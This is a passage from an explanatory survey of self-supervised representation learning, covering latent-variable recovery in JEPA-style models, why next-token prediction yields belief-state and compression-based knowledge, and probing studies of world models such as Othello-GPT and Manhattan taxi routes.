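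The losses are 0.20, 0.38 and 0.29. Any feature with mean 0 and variance 1 splits in this way into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree d keeps a correlation of ρᵈ. These correlations are the λs in Luthra and colleagues' analysis, and here they can be calculated exactly. The whole feature's correlation is a weighted average of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, so any weight on the nonlinear parts lowers it. To minimize the loss, all N outputs must therefore be linear. They must also be uncorrelated, which leaves only rotations and reflections.

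Real training never reaches the exact minimum. If the loss exceeds the best value for its outputs' variance by δ, and the outputs' covariance matrix differs from the ideal one by ε, Klindt and colleagues prove that

average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.9, ε = 0 and an excess loss of δ = 0.018, the error is at most 0.11, or about one percent of the total variance of 10 across ten latent variables. For ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss allows an error of up to 1.74, because linear and curved features have almost the same loss when the views are nearly identical.

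A rotation is harmless for some purposes. It preserves distances, so a robot planning the shortest route to a goal chooses the same actions in the learned coordinates as in the true ones, provided it knows how its actions change the state. The theorem does not cover that condition.

### Why the bell curve is special

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds that meet the three numbered conditions, only those with Gaussian latent variables guarantee linear recovery. The proof treats the views as snapshots of a variable that drifts continuously under steady noise. An encoder trained on such views learns the feature that changes most slowly. This feature is the variable itself only if the variable is pulled back towards its average with a force proportional to its distance from that average, which gives it a Gaussian distribution. With any other distribution, the slowest feature is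 a stretched version of the variable that keeps the order of its values but not their relative spacing.

The stretching can be mild. Suppose a variable wanders evenly between walls at −1 and 1. Its slowest feature is sin(πz/2), which maps 0.5 to 0.71 and 1 to 1, so the outer half of the range is compressed. A linear function of the variable still explains 98.6 percent of the feature's variance. The variable can therefore still be recovered closely when the guarantee fails, although other departures from the assumptions do more damage.

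Recovery can fail when some latent variables change much faster than others. Suppose one latent variable has ρ = 0.9 and another has ρ = 0.8. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.81, which is higher than the fast variable's 0.8, so an encoder with two outputs keeps the slow variable and its square and drops the fast one. Klindt and colleagues saw this happen in an experiment. Their theorem requires the fastest variable to change less than twice as fast as the slowest. Gaussian variables don't guarantee recovery either. If small values flip sign between views, the variables remain Gaussian but different features become the slowest.

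The Gaussian is unique only under these assumptions. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that a model with a Gaussian predictor recovers latent variables of any distribution, up to a linear map and a shift, provided that the true next state also has Gaussian scatter around its prediction. In that case, the information needed for recovery comes from the shape of the prediction errors.

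### From two variables to a robot arm

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on latent variables scrambled by a random network. They measured recovery by R², the share of the true variables' variance that a weighted sum of the learned numbers explains. Weighted sums of the raw scrambled data scored between 0.73 and 0.78. After training, SIGReg and VICReg both scored above 0.999 at every size from 2 to 2,048 variables. At 4,096 variables, both failed with batches of 256 examples, which cannot fill that many dimensions, but SIGReg scored 0.9994 with batches of 1,024. InfoNCE, the contrastive loss, did much worse from 64 variables upwards, probably because they kept one of its settings fixed at every size. The encoder had the same design as the scrambling network run backwards, so the test shows only that training finds the solution when the encoder can easily represent it.

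A harder test used 64-by-64-pixel images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles at random from the Gaussian world, R² rose with the correlation between views, from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. They then used angles from 10,000 recorded runs in which a trained controller moved the arm towards targets, taking frames a fixed number of steps apart as the two views:

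| Frames between the two views | Shoulder angle, read from the representation | Wrist angle, read from the representation | Representation, predicted from both angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

A negative score means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. The last column never exceeds 0.5, so at least half of what the encoder computed was not a linear function of the joint angles. But the encoder's output kept much of the angle information, and at 8 frames a linear probe could recover both joint angles fairly well. The recorded runs violate several assumptions at once. The wrist favours two positions, the shoulder sometimes turns past a half-circle, and the two joints change at different speeds. The experiment therefore cannot show which violation did the most harm.

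### Directions and angles

A joint angle does not fit a bell curve well, because 359 degrees is next to 1 degree. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to latent variables that live on curved surfaces. They proved that if the true state is spread evenly over a sphere, and the encoder must spread its outputs evenly over the same sphere, then training again recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. Such a state could be the direction from which a camera views an object. The Gaussian is therefore the only solution in flat space, but an even spread also works on a sphere.

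The sphere has an advantage over the Gaussian world because distorting a feature lowers its correlation more. With ρ = 0.9, the strongest curved feature has a correlation of 0.81 in the Gaussian world and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 on an ordinary sphere. This advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

Nicollier and colleagues then trained encoders on images from three simulated worlds, each with three target shapes. The scores are R² for recovering the true state:

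| True world | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a Gaussian position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Object seen from a random direction | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Arm with two evenly spread joint angles | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

A torus, the surface of a ring, is the natural shape for two angles. The 0.996 is the average of the five runs out of ten that worked. The other five averaged 0.597 and seem to have got stuck, perhaps after learning only one of the angles. The two low scores in the Gaussian column are partly due to the encoder having only two outputs. The test describes a direction by three numbers and a pair of angles by four, so two outputs limit the scores to about ⅔ and ½. Nicollier and colleagues removed this limit in a larger experiment with a 128-dimensional curved world, and the matching target still scored higher, 0.967 to 0.795.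 Choosing the matching target requires knowing the shape of the world, though, and nobody knows it for ordinary photographs.

### From a rotation to separate variables

A rotated representation keeps all the information about the hidden causes, but each of its numbers may mix several of them. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a nearby knife. If one learned number mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

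No test of the distribution can undo the rotation, because a round cloud looks the same from every side. Zheng and colleagues instead use the set of pixels that each latent variable affects, which they call its footprint. Suppose a picture has three pixels, and the first variable affects pixels 1 and 2 while the second affects pixels 2 and 3, making four dependencies. After a 45-degree turn, each learned number is a mixture of both variables and affects all three pixels, making six. DSReg searches the finished representation for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each variable, up to its order and sign, if no two variables have the same footprint and their effects never cancel exactly. One footprint may contain another, which earlier theories did not allow. If both variables affect all three pixels, the count is six before and after the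 turn, so the method cannot distinguish the original variables from the mixtures.

DSReg estimates the dependencies by fitting small linear models around selected examples. It then minimises the sum of the dependencies' absolute sizes, which is easier than minimising their number. With encoders trained on rendered images, it did as well as a rotation fitted using the true variables. Because a rotation loses no information, the scores of ordinary linear probes did not change. Simulated controllers that could use only a few of the learned numbers did better after the rotation. Locatello and colleagues had found no such benefit from separated variables when they looked at the number of labels needed.

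The condition on footprints may be hard to meet. If a cup can stand anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions each affect every pixel in some image. Their footprints over the whole dataset are therefore the same, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can be separated. The practical method might still separate them because it measures dependencies locally, but Zheng and colleagues tested it only on simulated or rendered data.

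Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, aim for less. They want one part of the representation to hold what two related scenes share, and the other part to hold what varies between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' method discards whatever varies, whereas SplitJEPA keeps it in a separate place. Consider one shared variable s and one varying variable v. LeJEPA recovers them up to a turn by some angle θ, so the first learned number is

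r = cos θ · s + sin θ · v

If two scenes have the same s, but v is 1 in one and 2 in the other, their values of r differ by sin θ. Training that forces the two values to agree makes sin θ zero, so r then depends on s alone. With many variables, this works only if the varying ones change in every direction somewhere in the data. If a camera's angle and the lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, so the method cannot distinguish that combination from shared content.

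In a simulated system, SplitJEPA raised recovery of the shared part from 0.961 to 0.998. Hua and colleagues also trained simulated robots to imitate 800 successful runs of pushing a cube. After the camera was moved, robots using only the shared part succeeded in 71.5 percent of trials, against 25.0 percent with plain LeJEPA features and 12.8 percent with raw images. However, the training pairs had included simultaneous views from two cameras, which already indicated that viewpoint does not matter. On the harder task of picking the cube up, the success rate with a moved camera was 30.3 percent.

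### How close are these worlds to real data?

DSReg and SplitJEPA both start from LeJEPA's rotation, so they inherit its assumptions. Klindt and colleagues defend the Gaussian assumption because variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. That argument suits continuous variables, such as the brightness of a room, better than binary ones, such as whether a dog is present. Klindt and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the world's latent variables are Gaussian.

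Other assumptions seem to fit ordinary pictures less well. Latent variables are seldom independent, since snow on the ground goes with heavy coats. A cup behind a box leaves no trace in the image, so no encoder could recover its position. In a street video the buildings hardly move while the pedestrians do, and their speeds differ by far more than a factor of two. The distortions used for photographs also differ from the theorem's noise. The theorem assumes that every variable shifts by a similar amount, but cropping a photograph of a dog can change the visible background completely while leaving the breed unchanged.

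The number of latent variables is also unknown. In a test with eight, an encoder with fewer outputs kept as many dimensions of the latent state as it had outputs, nearly intact, and lost the rest. Encoders with more than eight outputs generally recovered all eight dimensions.

Having many measurements may partly make up for not knowing how the latent variables are distributed. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) studies models that must learn this distribution from the data. Exact recovery fails in almost every case, but as the number of observed variables grows, the remaining ambiguity shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of that number. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of observed variables, but the result does not yet extend to general nonlinear processes, which include the way a camera forms an image.

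Klindt and colleagues conclude from the robot arm that moving it at random should give a better representation of its joints, because a controller that always moves toward a goal covers only a narrow, uneven part of the possible states. For natural images, they could test only a consequence of the theory, since nobody knows the true latent variables. They trained LeJEPA and DINO on the same ImageNet photographs and used linear probes to predict properties that people had annotated, such as an object's pose or an unusual background. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. LeJEPA averaged 0.677 and DINO 0.589, while DINOv2, trained on over a hundred times as many images, reached 0.656. The comparison cut every representation to 64 numbers, which probably lowered DINO's score more than LeJEPA's. All these scores are well below the 0.95 or higher that encoders reach in worlds built to fit the theorem,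 partly because the human annotations are noisy.

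## Why does predicting the next word teach a model so much?

A language model trains on sequences of text, without the pairs of views that let LeJEPA recover hidden causes. Its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next, but many kinds of knowledge can raise that probability. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column is log₂ of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

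| Text so far | Next token | Probability without the knowledge | Probability with it | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the old cabinet | are | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| The capital of Kenya is | Nairobi | 0.01 | 0.90 | 6.5 |
| 17 + 25 = | 42 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 6.6 |
| "The murderer," said the inspector, "is | (one of five suspects) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 2.2 |

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the detective novel to explain why good prediction requires understanding. To predict which of five suspects is guilty better than chance, a reader has to follow alibis and motives over hundreds of pages.

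The incentive to learn something in training depends on the total number of bits that knowledge saves. Subject-verb agreement helps with prediction in nearly every sentence, whereas working out who the murderer is may help only once in a detective novel. At the first GPT model's 4.2 bits per token, the total loss on a novel of 100,000 tokens is 420,000 bits, and identifying the murderer saves about 2 of them. Training therefore gives only a tiny incentive to learn detection, which is one reason to expect some abilities to appear much later in training than others.

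### A network that predicted letters and learned moods

An early example came from OpenAI, a year before GPT. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. In English, a byte is roughly one letter. The training loss did not measure whether a review was favourable.

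The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the network's representations of labelled reviews, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. On IMDB film reviews, the values of one unit fell into two separate groups, one for praise and one for complaint. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

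The unit also influenced what the network wrote. When the researchers held it at +1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it mostly produced complaints. This showed that the network used the unit in its predictions, which a linear probe alone could not have shown. A review that begins "Broke after two days" will probably stay negative, so tracking its tone helps the network predict hundreds of later letters.

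The network had learned what helps to predict product reviews, and its advantage shrank on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, its accuracy improved by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Its final accuracy of 95.22 percent was just below that of a linear classifier based on common word sequences. The network also did poorly at judging how similar in meaning two descriptions of pictures or videos were.

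### Keeping track of a hidden cause

The reviewer's mood is a latent variable, since the network has to infer it from the text. A coin shows the same thing with exact numbers. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and at first both are equally likely. Let b be the probability that it is the coin that favours heads. The best forecast of heads is then

forecast = 0.9·b + 0.1·(1 − b)

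Before any toss, b, the probability that the coin favours heads, is 0.5, and so is the forecast probability of heads. A coin that favours heads lands heads twice in a row with probability 0.81, and the other coin does so with probability 0.01. After two heads, b is 0.81/0.82 ≈ 0.988, and the forecast probability of a third head is 0.89. The expected loss of this forecast is 0.50 bits, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5.

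Each head multiplies the odds on the heads-favouring coin by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. A predictor therefore needs to know only the number of heads minus the number of tails. It could instead store a forecast for every sequence, but 20 tosses would require about a million entries. Either way, an ideal predictor must give different forecasts after sequences that support different beliefs about the coin.

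In more complicated processes, the belief contains more than the next forecast does. In a hidden Markov process, a hidden state changes at random according to fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. An observer's belief state is the list of probabilities it gives to the possible hidden states. When token x arrives, the belief in each state j becomes

new belief in j = Σᵢ (old belief in i) · P(emit x and move to j, from i) / P(x)

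One simple process writes 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", either the 1 or the 0 was the random digit, and the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A predictor that treated the two cases as the same would predict the next digit just as well but the one after it less well.

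In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote Sutskever's remark that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". They call this intuition natural but not formal. Their formal version is that a well-trained predictor should represent the belief state of an ideal observer, and they tested whether networks do this.

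Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT, on tokens from known hidden Markov processes. With three hidden states, a belief about the current state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. In one process, the beliefs that an ideal observer can hold form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers looked for a linear map from the network's 64 internal numbers to the three probabilities, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

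Another process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token forecasts only loosely (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

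Optimal prediction doesn't force a network to store beliefs in this linear form. Another researcher hand-built a transformer that solves the three-bit process without storing them this way. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network computes its forecasts by updating beliefs. Their processes had at most five hidden states and three tokens.

### From toy processes to language models

Text depends on many hidden variables at once, including the topic, the speaker and the mood. A full belief about these variables assigns a probability to every combination of their states. Five variables with three states each have 243 combinations, so a full belief takes 242 independent numbers, while a separate belief about each variable takes only 10 in total.

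Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, merged the outputs of five such hidden processes into a single stream, with a vocabulary of 432 tokens, and trained transformers on it. Nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. During training, the representations shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a separate set of perpendicular directions for each process, even in networks with room for all 242 dimensions. When the processes were not separable, the networks still learned to represent them separately at first, although this predicted less well, and added dimensions later.

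In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve to Llama 3.2, a Meta model with about a billion weights that was trained on ordinary text. After about 100 numbers, the model's forecasts roughly matched the curve. Its representations followed one smooth curved path as the average changed and another as the spread changed. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the forecasts quickly moved to the new average, but they became too spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle.

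Sarfati and colleagues then edited the representations to shift the forecast from 300 towards 700. Moving them halfway along a straight line gave the right average but far too much spread, whereas moving them along the bend mostly kept the spread correct. The forecasts can therefore be read from the shape and also depend on it, at least for lists of random numbers, which are unusual text.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while one of eight fixed vectors was added to its internal numbers, slightly changing its choice of words. The vectors were arranged in a ring, and after about 20 tokens the active vector was replaced by one of its two neighbours. A new model with 110 million weights, trained only on these documents, learned to track the hidden variable, which was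 the active vector. A linear probe on the new model identified this vector 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer that knew the rules and the writing model's probabilities.

To see how much the rules mattered, Jerpelea trained another model on documents in which the vector could jump to any of the other seven. This model matched the ideal observer's beliefs on the ring documents with an R² of 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the model trained on the ring. Most of the tracking therefore came from recognising each vector's effect on the words, but only the model trained on the ring arranged the eight values in ring order.

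The evidence is weakest for models whose training data wasn't built around a known hidden variable. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs, and found 13 candidates. The main test was whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled controls did. In one of the five, whose corners seemed to represent first, second and third person, Levinson could also push the model's text towards a chosen corner. This adds little evidence, because the candidate scored 0.419 and one of the random controls scored 0.358 on the same measure. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

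### Prediction as compression

Another argument for why prediction teaches so much applies to data from any source. It starts from the link between a model's loss and the compressed size of a text, which depends on a method called arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, and the coin is a small example.

Start with the line from 0 to 1 and divide it in proportion to the forecasts. Heads gets the stretch from 0 to 0.5. If the first toss is heads, divide that stretch again. The forecast for a second head is 0.82, so two heads get the stretch from 0 to 0.41, and three heads get 0 to 0.365. To send the sequence, the program sends a binary fraction that identifies the final stretch, and a receiver with the same predictor reverses the steps. A narrower stretch needs more digits:

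code length ≈ −log₂(width of the stretch) = Σ −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

The sum on the right is the model's total loss, and the real code is at most about two bits longer than that for the whole message. Three heads take about 1.5 bits, and two heads followed by a tail take about 4.5.

Delétang and colleagues used the predictions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3 percent of their original size. Gzip, a standard compression program, reached 32.3 percent. Although Chinchilla was trained on text, it also compressed image data to less than half its size and speech to about a fifth, beating the standard formats for pictures and sound. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the image files larger, and the smallest nearly doubled their size. Chinchilla could adapt to an unfamiliar kind of data within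 a single 2,048-byte chunk.

These figures leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed Wikipedia text together would be about 14,008 percent of the text's original size. Delétang and colleagues estimate that a model of this kind would save more space than it takes up only on terabytes of data.

For an ideal predictor, the argument becomes a theorem. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that averages the forecasts of every possible computer program and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L). Because the average includes every program q with at least that weight,

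total loss of the ideal predictor ≤ total loss of q + length of q in bits

Suppose a billion-bit program predicted human text superbly. Over 10 trillion tokens, the ideal predictor's average loss would be at most 0.0001 bits per token higher than that program's, even if nobody told it which program to use. Its forecasts would come to reflect any regularity that a reasonably short program can exploit, including the rules of arithmetic.

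Sutskever extended this idea to unlabelled data in a 2023 talk at Berkeley's Simons Institute, and dated it to work at OpenAI in about 2016. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, a set of notes on the talk, he wanted to use compression to give unsupervised learning a foundation like the one statistical theory gives supervised learning. In supervised learning, a low error on enough training examples guarantees a low error on new examples of the same kind. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because the training loss measures one task and users care about another.

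Sutskever's answer was to imagine compressing two datasets together. Let X be a large body of unlabelled text and Y the answers to some later task. If C gives the compressed size, a good compressor satisfies

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y) + a small constant

Suppose compressing dataset X alone takes 1,000 bits, compressing the answers Y alone takes 100, and compressing both together takes 1,040. Patterns in X then save 60 bits on Y, so they help predict the answers. The shortest program that produces both datasets uses every shared regularity that a program can exploit, so an ideal learner needs only to compress all its data. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* sums up the core idea as good compressors becoming good predictors.

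### What the argument leaves open for real networks

No computer can carry out the ideal procedure, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given dataset. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights of one network, and no theorem guarantees that it comes close to the ideal. Sutskever's argument treats training as a search through the programs a large network can express, which is an analogy rather than a proof.

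The theorem also limits only the total loss, so a network that never learned to identify the murderer in detective novels would lose two bits per novel and still be an excellent compressor. If X and Y share nothing, compressing X doesn't help with Y, however well the compressor works.

Compression doesn't determine how a network represents what it has learned, either. Two networks can make identical predictions with different internal representations, as the hand-built transformer for the three-bit process shows. Sutskever acknowledged in the talk that compression does not explain why linear probes work so well.

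In practice, models that compress text better tend to be more capable. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared some thirty public models and found that average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed text. The models also differed in size and training data, so the result doesn't show that a lower loss by itself produces any particular ability.

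### Can a predictor be better than the authors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained to predict text written mostly by people is not necessarily limited to their level of ability.

His clearest example is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the page only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the primes. If the first prime has 300 digits, guessing each digit adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the model's loss, or about 1,000 bits in total. A model that could factor the product would avoid nearly all of that loss.

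Predicting ordinary text can be harder than writing it. Scientists learn an experiment's results by running it, but a model has to predict the results reported in their paper. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing them well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who convincingly plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. The loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the level of any human author.

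The most serious objection comes from a commenter on the post, who accepts that human ability is not a ceiling but argues that the difficulty of the task is a poor guide to what a network will learn. Every network has limited computing power, and training uses it where it improves prediction most. Learning to factor enormous numbers would improve predictions on very few pages and take a great deal of computation. Similarly, there is no upper limit to how hard it is for people to predict everything that reaches their senses. Trying to do so has led some people to detect the Higgs boson, but it has not enabled anyone to predict lottery numbers.

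The same commenter questions Yudkowsky's further claim that it would be surprising if GPTs came to think as humans do. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors may be to run a process like the one that caused them. A model could then gain much of its ability by copying human reasoning steps, and how far it goes beyond them would depend on its architecture and resources. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to refute the supposed ceiling, and the two agree on that point.

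*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a language model learns from nearly all sources of written text, so it can draw on broader knowledge than any one person has. How far prediction alone can deepen its reasoning is harder to measure, because developers now also train their strongest models with rewards.

A model's output can also understate its ability. If a prompt looks like a weak student's homework, the most probable continuation contains a weak student's mistakes, even if the model could work out the right answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model asked to predict humans can produce work beyond that of anyone in its training text, for example by predicting a more capable person who might exist in the future. On this view, the model still cannot show abilities beyond those of any conceivable human when predicting people, so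 it could have abilities that this kind of prompting would never reveal.

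## Do these models learn how the world works, or shortcuts?

A network can predict text or video well without tracking the things they describe. A model that completes taxi routes might follow the taxi's position on an internal map, or it might use thousands of local rules, such as "a turn east often follows a long run north". Researchers call the map a world model and the collection of rules a bag of heuristics. The two are hard to tell apart on ordinary routes.

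According to *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on board games, recent work has converged on a definition. A world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. (In reinforcement learning the term usually means something else, an explicit model of how the state changes over time.)

Researchers look for a world model in three ways. They use a probe to try to read the state from the network's internal numbers. They edit those numbers and check whether the output changes to match. They also test the network in situations its training did not cover, or adapt it to a new task that depends on the same state.

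Reading the state is the easiest test and, since a network may not use what a probe finds, the weakest evidence. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, and a flexible probe may work out the state from that by itself, as the textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. Part of the state may also be easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on probing, therefore sets a floor, the accuracy that is possible without the computation in question, and reports the share of the remaining distance that a probe covers:

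headroom recovered = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

### A board learned from lists of moves

The best-known experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours, but a game's record lists only the squares played, such as F4 or D6.

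Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on 20 million such lists from games of random legal moves. They gave the network, Othello-GPT, no information about the rules or the shape of the board. After training, its most probable next move was illegal in 0.01 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent before. Memorising games does not explain this. The researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

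They then tried to read the colour of each square from the network's internal numbers. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong. A two-layer probe got 1.7 percent wrong, while the same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network. This comparison partly answers the worry that the probe worked out the colours itself, since it could not do so from just any encoding of the moves.

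The editing test gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it cannot have memorised the right moves.

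In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, so a disc that stays black alternates between "mine" and "yours". To recover "black", a probe has to combine the square's label with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot do that. Linear probes worked with the relative labels, and adding a vector to the model's internal numbers was enough to change the predicted moves.

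This result has held up. *How High Is 0.6?* compares its linear probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. The probe reached an accuracy of 0.99 and closed 92 percent of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, which implies a baseline of about 0.88. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) could read the board even from a single-layer network.

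The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from Othello-GPT that "LLMs build world models" and, with qualifications, that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that the network learned to represent the board state and uses that representation to predict moves, but argues that calling it a "world model" does not by itself justify any wider claim about understanding.

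### Legal turns on an impossible map

Othello-GPT's low rate of illegal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it looks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move on more than 99 percent of boards. Two boards can also allow the same next move but differ in what is possible many moves later.

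Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a model with the right world model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after only one of them.

They applied these tests to routes in Manhattan, using data with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point and a destination, then the directions between them ("east", "north" and so on). They trained some transformers on shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, some on shortest paths through a randomly distorted version of the map, and some on random walks.

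| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read by a linear probe | Same-state score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
| Distorted shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 74% |

All the models did very well on legal turns and on the probe, and the first one found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of places. But they mostly failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors would not have produced this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's error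 rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

To create the detours, a program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. A driver with a map would have found another route. But when each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced, about a third of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths failed.

The random-walk model handled detours far better, probably because random walks cover places and directions that efficient routes avoid, and a model that loses track of its position there makes bad predictions. It also had the most training data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest paths. But the model trained on 31 million distorted shortest paths did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest paths, so the variety of routes probably mattered more than their number. The pattern was the same in Othello, where the network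 trained on random games did well on both tests and played nearly perfectly through detours. The network trained on about 110,000 championship games failed, although the two had scored similarly on the older tests.

So the same training method can produce something close to a usable map or a set of rules that works only on familiar routes, depending on which situations the data contain. Those models were trained only on routes or games, but Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4, among the strongest models of 2024, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. Yet when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues for each set.

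### Ellipses or forces

Physics has an example of good prediction without an underlying law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that can't be solved with Kepler's ellipses.

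In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer makes the same step. They trained a 109-million-weight model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, using 1 percent of the true forces for our solar system, but its force predictions were poor.

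In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's forces. For one sample of systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

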